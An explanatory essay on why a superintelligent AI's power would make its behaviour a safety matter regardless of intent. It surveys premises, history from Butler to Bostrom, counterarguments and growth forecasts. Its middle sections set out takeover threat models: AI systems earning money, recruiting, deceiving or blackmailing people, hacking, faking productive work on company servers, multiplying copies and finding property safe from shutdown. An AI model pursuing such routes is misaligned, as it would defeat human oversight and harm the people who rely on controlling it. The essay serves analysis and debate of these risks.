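# Why the power of a superintelligent AI makes its behaviour a safety matter, whatever anyone intends

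## What does the argument claim?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system would be powerful enough to change the world drastically, so its behaviour would matter for everyone's safety even if neither it nor its makers meant any harm. A drastic change here means one that alters the conditions on which human societies or human lives depend. Extinction is the extreme case, but a lasting loss of human control over major economic and political decisions would also count.

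The reasoning has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would have the power to change the world drastically.
2. Which changes occurred would depend on its behaviour.
3. Large changes tend to be bad for humans unless someone chose them with human needs in view.
4. Good behaviour does not come automatically with intelligence.

The conclusion is that people must secure the good behaviour of such a system, whether or not anyone intends harm. Premises 1 and 2 establish that a great deal depends on what the system does. Premise 3 rules out relying on luck for a good outcome, and premise 4 rules out relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to bring one about unprompted. None of the four premises depends on malice, so the conclusion would still follow if nobody was malicious.

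Each premise can fail separately. Critics of premise 1 may doubt that cleverness brings much power, and critics of premise 2 may think that markets and governments would push events the same way whatever one machine did. Critics of premise 3 can point out that much technological change was unplanned, yet technology has left most people better off. A partial answer is that customers, courts and voters could refuse the inventions that hurt them, so human needs did shape the result, whereas premise 3 concerns changes that aren't filtered in this way. Critics of premise 4 expect a mind that reasons well about everything else to reason its way to decent values too.

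### The terms, in a bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many bottles it can't sell that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

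*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tasks. The control program's capability, for example, is measured by how many sound bottles it can get out of the machinery in an hour. *Power* is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on capability but also on access, resources and the resistance met. The same program running on a laptop with no cable to the machines has the same capability but no power over the factory. If it is connected to the company's bank account and authorised to buy sand and gas, its power grows but its capability doesn't change. A foreman who walks through the warehouse every evening and can reach the main switch reduces that power.

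*Intent* is what a person or system means to bring about. The owner's intent was to make a profit. An *agent* is a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, and its *goal* is whatever outcome its choices tend to bring about, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Wiener's factory is barely an agent because it runs a fixed routine. If the owner replaced the routine with software that predicts which purchases, shifts and loans will yield the most bottles and chooses accordingly, the software would be an agent. Its goal would be to make as many bottles as possible, though the owner's intent would still be profit. *Behaviour* is everything the system does, including effects nobody intended, so the factory's behaviour includes the full warehouse and the bankruptcy as well as the bottles.

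The factory example illustrates premises 2 to 4 on a small scale, but not premise 1, because the damage is limited to one man's solvency. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want), gives a sense of how much more power premise 1 would require. It concerns agents that can be "decisive in the big-picture scale of events". The entry gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for this, because a system could become decisive in several ways. It might learn fields its designers never built in, understand human minds well enough to manipulate them, or find real-world strategies that no one foresaw. Mastery of one branch of engineering might be enough. On Arbital's account, a system that could design proteins and progress from there to molecular machinery would have potentially pivotal capabilities,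 however it performed in other fields.

Premise 1 is about superintelligence, but the rest of the argument would apply to any system once it became decisive, which could happen before it beat humans at nearly everything. Conversely, a superintelligence on a disconnected laptop, with nobody reading its output, would not be decisive.

### Two phrases with two meanings each

"Regardless of intent" may refer to the intent of the makers or of the machine. On the first reading, the claim is that decent people with good aims could still build something disastrous. One objection is that humans design these systems and so control what they are like, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid a catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) find this objection reasonable in principle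 but doubt that it holds in practice. Developers today mostly train systems by feedback and do not specify how the system should do its task, so unwanted behaviour may be hard to foresee before release. Well-meaning developers and regulators may then lack the means to prevent it. This reply holds only to the extent that such behaviour is hard to foresee, which is an empirical matter.

On the second reading, the missing intent is the machine's own. Bales and colleagues point out that the case for machines gaining power assumes only that the systems are very good at tasks useful for gaining power. It does not assume consciousness, personhood or humanlike desires, so it is not answered by the objection, sometimes raised, that a computer has no will and cannot want to hurt anyone. Replying more bluntly to a philosophy student who has "proved" that no deterministic machine can be truly intelligent,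 Arbital says that it hardly matters whether a program is called intelligent if it is building a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star to capture its energy).

The readings need separate treatment because reassurance about one does not extend to the other. The bottle-factory owner can be kind and the software free of spite, and he still goes bankrupt. An early fictional example of harm without ill intent is Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, which Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) lists in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. Williamson's machines follow the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", yet they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows that the idea of harm without ill intent is coherent.

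An AI can cause harm even when it does what people intend. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo collects six arguments for working on AI safety. Under the heading of misuse and vulnerabilities, he mentions projects such as climate engineering that people hand to an AI without enough oversight. A software bug could then cause a catastrophe that no one wanted, even though the AI was pursuing the goal it was given.

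The description of a superintelligence as "one of many agents" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a superintelligence would be one of many possible minds. Human minds are a small subset of these, and an artificial mind could be very different from them. This reading supports premise 4, because if many sorts of mind are possible, high intelligence alone does not guarantee human concerns. But engineers do not pick designs at random from all the possible minds. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals that systems end up with.

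The phrase can also mean one system among many that exist at the same time, and then it bears on premises 1 and 2. If a hundred bottle factories compete, perhaps no single control program decides much. The systems might check one another. But software is easy to copy, and Bales and colleagues observe that a large population of cooperating systems could gather considerable collective power. Ngo adds that aligning many agents with many people is much harder than aligning one agent with one person, because people disagree and the agents faithful to them may fight over those disagreements. The two meanings are independent, so knowing that there will be many AI systems does not tell us whether any of them shares human concerns.

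### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would in time be "the inferior race", and he recommended destroying every machine. His version was a fable about evolution. Alan Turing reasoned from computing in his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which described ways machines might learn and improve. He concluded, in the passage that lukeprog quotes, that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. This is premise 1 in outline, though the quoted passage doesn't explain how thinking better leads to being in charge.

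Wiener's 1960 paper added that a machine's makers can mean well and still fail to control it. Checkers programs had already refuted the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in, since after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who programmed them. Wiener also warned that a machine may act so fast that human criticism arrives long after it could have helped. If people cannot interfere once the action has begun, they need to be sure at the outset that the purpose in the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, military planners might train a machine on a war game, since nobody can gather enough experience from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also doubted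 that a servant could be both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent, and compared the case with a clever Greek slave who ends up governing his less intelligent Roman master.

The statistician I. J. Good stated premise 2 almost word for word. In a 1959 paper that lukeprog excerpts, he expected machines to design better machines until all the problems of science and technology passed to them, and wrote that utopia or extermination would "depend on how the problem is handled by the machines". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and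 an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a piece in Gizmodo, those who quote this passage nearly always drop both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence. Together they show that Good thought the machine necessary but did not assume it would be docile. In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not keep it under control. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

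In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the term "artificial intelligence" covers a far wider range of possible minds than the human species does, and that the intuitions people have formed about one another are a poor guide to it. A brief from the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, described indifference as a more plausible danger than hostility, because human survival requires scarce resources for which AI systems may have other uses.

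The philosopher Nick Bostrom assembled the parts of the argument in two works, both called *Superintelligence*. In the first, a short essay, Bostrom (2009) traced humanity's dominant position to its brains and listed advantages that machines would have over those brains, such as speed and easy copying. He left open whether the result would be good or bad, but thought much might depend on the initial conditions people create. His 2014 book gave premise 4 a theoretical basis in the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The book linked this premise to power through instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and survival help with most goals.

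According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a summary posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement, Bostrom also relied in the book on a sudden jump in the capabilities of one system. The jump explained how a single AI could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else and why people could not solve the problem by trial and error. Premises 1 to 4 can all still be true without such a jump. But if capabilities rise gradually, people have more time to observe how weaker systems behave and to correct some mistakes while the mistakes are still small.

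### The argument from large impacts

People often replace the four premises with a looser argument that AI will be a very big deal, so it must be important to work on making it go well. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, set out this argument in order to question it in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He gave it three premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will make the distant future very different from the present, and AI stands out among technologies for the size of the changes it could bring. People conclude from these premises that work on AI offers great leverage over the future.

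Garfinkel found the premises largely convincing but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity, steel and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early on that would foreseeably have improved their effects in a lasting way. He asked his audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants "this industry thing" to go well for people living today. The man lives at the start of one of the largest changes in history but can do very little about its long-run course. To have leverage, he would need something that could go either way and would then stay that way. Large stakes may be necessary for leverage, but they are not sufficient. Garfinkel still favoured work on AI safety and governance because it had plausible routes to a lasting effect, few people were doing it, and no rival cause offered much assurance either.

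Ngo named this the "argument from large impacts". In his weak version, AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. He answers Garfinkel's objection with what he calls a guess, that AI will develop faster than industry did, so fewer people will hold power during the transition and the outcome will be easier to influence. But speed could also make the outcome harder to influence, because it leaves less time to find out what ought to be done, which was Wiener's complaint about fast machines.

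*Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The argument starts from the premise that AI will have a large impact on the world when it is developed, and infers that it will therefore have a large effect on humanity's long-term course. It adds that bigger developments are more worth influencing, other things equal, and that AI currently looks tractable to influence. It concludes that AI is especially worth trying to influence. The page also lists objections. One is that nobody has said what counts as a single "development", and any group of inventions will look big if enough of them are counted as one. Another is that size helps people dismiss trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, but is a bad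 guide for choosing between two enormous problems when one's own contribution to either will be tiny.

When someone chooses which problem to work on, how easily they can influence the outcome matters as much as the scale of the problem, and AI Impacts recommends treating this ease of influence as a quantity. If S is the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one, and Δp is how much a piece of work raises the chance of the good one, the work is worth S × Δp. If the stakes in AI are a hundred times those of another problem, but a person's influence on AI is a thousand times smaller, that person does ten times as much good by working on the other problem.

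*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later list from AI Impacts, shortens the argument to two steps: AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. This version is about danger, while the earlier one was about where to spend effort. It also invites a different objection, that few people consider electricity producers an existential risk, even though ending the world's electricity supply would have an enormous impact.

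The electricity example does little to weaken the four premises, because premises 2 to 4 don't rely on size alone. They add that the outcome depends on the conduct of a system which may not act with human needs in view. The leverage objection is more serious, since a duty to secure good behaviour presupposes that somebody can secure it. But developers have more control than the Englishman in 1780, who had no say over industry as a whole. They choose how to train a particular system, what access to give it and whether to release it at all. If no one could secure its behaviour, the premises would count against building it. Garfinkel's doubt still applies to whether one developer's restraint would change much while others pressed ahead.

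### The second species

AI Impacts lists Ngo's strong version of the argument from large impacts separately, under its own name. In this version, humans control the world to the extent they do because of their intelligence, and AI would make them the second most intelligent species on the planet. They should therefore expect the more intelligent entities to end up controlling the future, unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it. Ngo wrote in 2019 that nobody had found any.

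The comparison with steam and steel fails here because a steam engine changes the world a great deal without choosing anything, whereas a second species would itself choose some of what happens. People's lack of influence, which Garfinkel treated as a reason to work on something else, therefore becomes the harm itself. Gorillas' prospects now depend more on what humans do than on what gorillas do, even though hardly any human wishes them ill.

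The argument is logically loose, and some of its supporters admit this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, calls it "very far from airtight" but likes it as an intuition pump, saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. AI Impacts also lists the objection that intelligence does not seem to bring dominance among other animals. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than moths but do not rule them. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human, but that gives it no control over people. These cases refute the idea that any cognitive advantage brings control, but not the narrower claim that Bales and colleagues prefer, which is about skill at the particular tasks that gain power, such as persuasion, making money and developing weapons.

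AI Impacts also objects, citing human history, that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised peoples eventually regained their independence. This is a fair reason not to infer extinction from superior ability. It is less reassuring about drastic change in general, since foreign rule changed how generations of colonised people lived.

The most serious objection is to premise 1. Humans may dominate other species because they communicate and store what they learn in culture and artifacts, and individual intelligence may have little to do with it. A lone human without tools or teachers is no great threat to a gorilla. If so, intelligence alone would not make a machine powerful. It would also need access to a civilisation's accumulated knowledge and equipment. Knowledge is easier to get, because developers train AI systems on a large portion of the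 written record. Equipment, money and human cooperation are harder to get, and premise 1 depends on whether a superintelligence could get them.

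## How would superior intelligence become power?

Accounts of how a superintelligence could obtain these things usually list the advantages a machine mind could have over a human one, then describe how the AI would use them to gain influence.

### What a machine mind could have

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares the components of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion cycles, some ten million times as many. Signals travel about a million times faster through optical links than along nerves. But a computer may need a huge number of cycles to do what a brain does in one round of firing, so these ratios don't measure how much faster a computer would think. Estimates for whole systems are much lower. Dario Amodei, who runs the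 AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that slow software or the physical world may limit it.

A faster machine has an advantage over slower competitors, even if they would eventually reach the same answers. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post, makes this point with a story about a potion that lets one company's employees do the same work ten times faster. The post predicts that the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. That is probably too strong, because the company would still have to wait for its suppliers, its customers and the courts. But it could win contracts and patents before its rivals did, an advantage it would lose if they became as fast.

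The next advantage is that an artificial mind can be copied. It takes decades to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Bostrom notes that a copy of an artificial mind starts work with everything its predecessors knew. Once one system can do a job, the number of copies that can do it depends on the hardware available.

Bostrom thought that better architectures and learning methods might matter even more than speed or memory, though they are harder to predict. More thinking cannot always make up for a lack of better thinking. For example, a thousand novices voting on chess moves will lose to a grandmaster however long they confer.

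Copies may also coordinate more easily than people do. Large organisations spend much of their effort on briefing people and settling rivalries, whereas copies begin with the same knowledge and similar dispositions. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Rodriguez, imagined one to five companies that each run a million copies of their best one to three models. About ten minds, he said, would then "get to decide almost everything". However, if one copy makes a mistake, all the others are likely to make it too, and copies that work for different customers may pursue different ends.

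### From advantage to influence

Money is the most general route to influence because it can buy most of the others. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky (2022) describes AI systems that earn money by trading in financial markets and developing valuable intellectual property. They could spend the proceeds on hardware to run more copies of themselves, which would earn more money. Renting a server rarely requires anyone to appear in person, and human associates could sign any contracts that do require it.

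A second route to power is through human helpers. A system without a body can pay people to act for it, and a freelancer who takes instructions over the internet may never learn whether the client is human. The system could also persuade, deceive or blackmail people into helping. Karnofsky includes honest promises among the possible methods, such as better treatment later for people who help now.

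A system that finds security holes could take control of machines without permission. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems on a company's servers might fake the signs of profitable work while using the hardware for something else. Scientific research is a slower route to power because it needs experiments, but it can produce tools and weapons that nobody else has.

Finally, users may hand authority to AI systems. Karnofsky expects that people will do most of the work of making these systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would let them take part in high-level decisions, and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. This route matters most for an argument that assumes no malice, because a system with no interest in power could still acquire a great deal of it.

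Bostrom's 2014 book sorts the relevant skills into six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, lists how each could help a system take control of the world. Each skill also needs something from outside the system to have any effect.

| Superpower | What it would be for | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Computing power, and some way to alter its own design |
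| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Information about the people and institutions involved |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering decisions | People who read or listen |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | A network connection, and flaws in other people's software |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Laboratories, materials and time |
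| Economic productivity | Making money | Customers, and a way to hold and spend what they pay |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that was the best hacker in the world would not have a hacking superpower unless it could outdo all the other hackers and defenders together. But he thinks one strong skill could supply others, so a system very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked.

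Carlsmith sets a lower bar, "advanced capability", which a system meets if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can also meet the condition. Carlsmith admits that he chose it to be closer to necessary for danger than sufficient, and that some systems that meet it might threaten nobody. He adds that the tasks that confer power change with circumstances. For example, skill at hacking would gain a system less if every bank had an equally skilled machine looking for flaws in its defences.

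A system with one of Bostrom's superpowers would be powerful almost by definition, so the hard question is whether any system would reach that level. Carlsmith's condition is easier to meet, but he needs further argument to show that a system that meets it would gain power over events.

In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI could gain a large part of the world's wealth just by trading shares. Another replied that, before that happened, the world would close the electronic markets and make buyers sign on paper in person. Property is only worth something while other people honour the rules that protect it, and they can change those rules. However, this defence works best against a single conspicuous winner. People might never use it if thousands of ordinary businesses slowly came to depend on the same few systems.

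### How many copies?

Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not need to be superintelligent to become very powerful, because systems with merely human abilities could be extremely numerous. His estimate rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used in training could then run the system for

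10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is about 300 million copies working at once for a year. Karnofsky estimates that this is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The calculation assumes that the system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. It treats the system as a single model that developers train in one enormous run, which Karnofsky says is a simplification. It also assumes that hardware good at training is equally good at running copies, and that there is useful work for all the copies.

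The number of copies is proportional to the computing power used in training, so a system that needed less of it would give its makers fewer workers. If training took 10^27 FLOP and each copy still needed as much computing power to run, the makers could run about 300,000 copies for a year. An earlier arrival therefore tends to mean a smaller workforce, unless the copies also need less computing power to run or the owner has far more hardware than training required.

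Later figures support the same conclusion. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and he says this matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. A few million is roughly a hundredth of Karnofsky's headcount, but Amodei's instances would also work faster than people. A million of them at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, and three million at a hundred times human speed would match Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei's instances would therefore do between a thirtieth as much work as Karnofsky's and the same amount. Amodei's company sells such systems and his figures are a projection, so the upper end deserves some caution.

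Three hundred million remote workers would not be powerful as a group if they only filled in spreadsheets for thousands of separate employers. Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and supposes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity. He compares them to a huge, skilled population on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. His estimate is evidence about how much such a population could do, but it leaves open whether the copies would ever act together.

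Karnofsky also considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He thinks a large population of AI systems could probably find property safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent it for them. He also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few copies, because a great deal of computing power would then be available for hire, and a single system that broke out could use it to multiply. He describes the details as speculative. The second scenario requires a system to copy itself, find money and rent machines without anyone noticing, which would be hard for a system that people are watching closely.

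### Did brains put humans in charge?

The comparison with other species is meant to show that intelligence leads to power. Bostrom argues that a modest improvement in brains gave humans their power over other animals, so a larger improvement in machine intelligence might give machines as much power over humans. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts this because brains had grown much more before humans appeared than they did at the last step, and the earlier growth brought no such power. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that Bostrom need not assume that power rises in step with intelligence. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite important limits on human power, and an AI would not have to be all-powerful to have a similar advantage over humans.

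Magnus Vinding (2020) objects in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that culture, more than individual brains, put humans in charge. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at certain maze games. Humans differ mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits gave them a symbolic language that can express science, and technology that each generation improves. Early humans presumably had much the same potential as people today, but they had no physics or power stations. Most of the gap in power between chimpanzees and modern humans therefore arose through culture after early humans appeared, so comparing brains does not account for it.

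Vinding describes both developments as steps from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. A future system could make physics more accurate, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He also cites chess as evidence that human ability ranges widely. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player on record, reached 2882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

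The chess figures can also support the opposite conclusion. A gap of 700 points means the weaker player can expect to score about 1.5 percent, so even the world champion would lose nearly every game. A small remaining distance to perfection may be enough to decide a contest. Understanding the opponent doesn't remove the problem either, since the generals of a small country may know exactly how a large air force works and still be unable to stop it.

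Vinding's account of culture is more convincing, and it gives good reason to doubt that one clever machine in isolation would become very powerful. But a new AI system would get much of human culture from its training. If humans became powerful through shared learning and cooperation, a population of AI copies that could pass every lesson to one another would be well equipped to do the same. A participant in the reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter similarly suggested that machines with more bandwidth and better storage and retrieval could be very powerful for this reason.

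Vinding's second objection, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, is that cognitive ability is not the same as the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They might improve their machines sooner, but they would still have to wait for mines, factories and lorries. Vinding sees no good reason to put the chance that one self-improving system overpowers human civilisation much above one in a thousand.

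This is a strong point about how fast new equipment can appear, but a system could also gain power by redirecting equipment that already exists, much as a company that buys another takes control of its factories. Vinding also mainly disputes the idea that a single system will take over. He finds it very plausible that beings we would recognise as biological humans will not control most of the future.

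Carlsmith points out that the comparison with chimpanzees is incomplete, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will decide much about how they build AI systems and how much power they give them.

### AI as a normal technology

That decision is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so needs no technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

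Narayanan and Kapoor separate power from intelligence and argue that power is what matters for AI's effects. They consider intelligence poorly defined as a comparison between species, and impossible to measure on a single scale. Modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in biology, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, which makes the people who use it more powerful too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

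They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most real work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In other fields, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

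They also expect AI to spread slowly, because a new method must become a useful product and organisations must then change how they work. Factories had electricity for decades before it raised productivity much, because the large gains came only after owners had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. In those tests, it had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn by crashing. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for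 only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Finally, people can refuse AI systems the access that would give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as two steps: growing capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. They would prevent the first step, while others who worry about superintelligence mostly have little hope of preventing it and try to make powerful systems well behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be returned to its engineers. Companies can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. The market also discourages badly controlled AI, because it makes too many costly errors. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, was more aggressive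 than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

Supporters of premise 1 can accept the distinction between intelligence and power, because Carlsmith's condition covers only tasks that tend to confer power. The disagreement is about whether very capable systems will obtain power in practice.

The claim about people who use AI is harder to assess, because it is true almost by definition. If a person and an AI are judged together, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair, even when the person contributes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If that became true of investment or military planning, people would still sign the decisions, but they would be approving moves they could not judge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important fields to turn out like chess. Experiments have already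 cast some doubt on their prediction about persuasion by finding language models more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates, though people lose much less by conceding a debate than by acting against their own interests.

Slow adoption affects when power passes to AI systems more than whether it does. The delay is valuable because it gives people time to find and withdraw faulty systems. But factories were slow to adopt electricity, and nearly all of them eventually did. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the advanced but controlled AI they describe. Some fields also move faster than factories did. Some software companies now let AI write most of their code, and software is where an AI system could most easily gain access to other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have dangerous equipment and strong reasons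 not to fall behind.

The main reply on access is that people will grant it because they benefit from doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that a person who must approve every action will either become a rubber stamp or lose business to a less safe competitor. They therefore favour audits and monitoring, which leave most individual decisions to the AI. They also describe the wish to let AI do larger tasks without human involvement as an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the risks to discourage it. Carlsmith gives a reason why the temptation would be strong. The ability to plan and an understanding of who controls what are useful for selling products, running research programmes and winning elections, so buyers will want systems that are skilled at using authority.

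Making a system prove itself in minor tasks first is a safeguard against crude failures. It is weaker against faults that appear only when a system has more power, because minor tasks cannot reveal them. It would also give the most capable systems the most access, since systems would gain access by doing well. And every owner has to apply the safeguard, because one careless owner could cause damage far beyond its own business. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the collapse of a very large company might also cause civilisation to collapse, so they recommend spreading power over AI more widely.

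### What the power premise needs besides intelligence

For premise 1 to hold, a superintelligence would also need enough computing power to work quickly or in many copies. It would need some way to act, such as a network connection, a bank account, or people who follow its advice. Its rivals would have to lack equally good systems, and the people able to cut off its access would have to be unwilling to do so or act too late.

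These conditions depend partly on intelligence, so it would be a mistake to estimate a probability for each and multiply them as if they were independent. A system that earns money can buy computing power. If it gives good advice, people become more willing to follow its next suggestion, and if it is skilled at finding security flaws, it can open connections that nobody approved. The system has less control over resistance, which depends on what rivals have built and what other people notice, but resistance also tends to weaken as reliance grows. A bank can easily refuse to install a new system, but after running its accounts on that system for ten years, it would find it very hard to switch the system off over a weekend.

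## How large could the change be, and what would limit it?

A superintelligence with a network connection, plenty of money and cooperative owners would have some power, but premise 1 requires enough power to change the world drastically. The strongest form of the premise adds that this is almost certain. Forecasters have tried to estimate the size of the change by asking how fast technology could advance if machines did the research, and how fast industry could grow if they did the work.

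### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure a century of progress by what the world gained between 1925 and 2025, including penicillin, the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and the digital computer.

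Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution, grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, the stock of hardware for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Multiplying the two gives 25. They note that in late 2022 a million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes) from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and that less than three years later the same number from a better model cost about $0.04.

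This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while machines do little of it, but the total rises sharply once machines do as much as people. If people and machines each contribute 100 units of effort in one year, people will contribute 104 the next year and machines 2,500.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort. The easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more work, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. They find that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or slightly less than double every year. They compare that growth with two cases for the ten years after AI research effort matches human effort.

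| Growth over the decade | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training models | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort (the product of the three) | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The aggressive case assumes a software version of Good's intelligence explosion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would keep accelerating. The conservative case does not assume one, and it still exceeds the requirement by a factor of more than 10,000.

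The margin is so wide that errors in the individual growth rates matter little, but an error in the model itself would matter more. Economists fitted such models to a world in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has seen what happens when it grows fivefold. Duplication might also be much worse among machines than among people, since a million copies of one system may all produce the same idea at once. And the calculation starts from the point at which machines can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. A superintelligence could do that by definition, but the calculation does not estimate when one will exist.

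Others besides Forethought have made similar forecasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is weak evidence about the speed itself, because experts on AI are not necessarily experts on economic growth.

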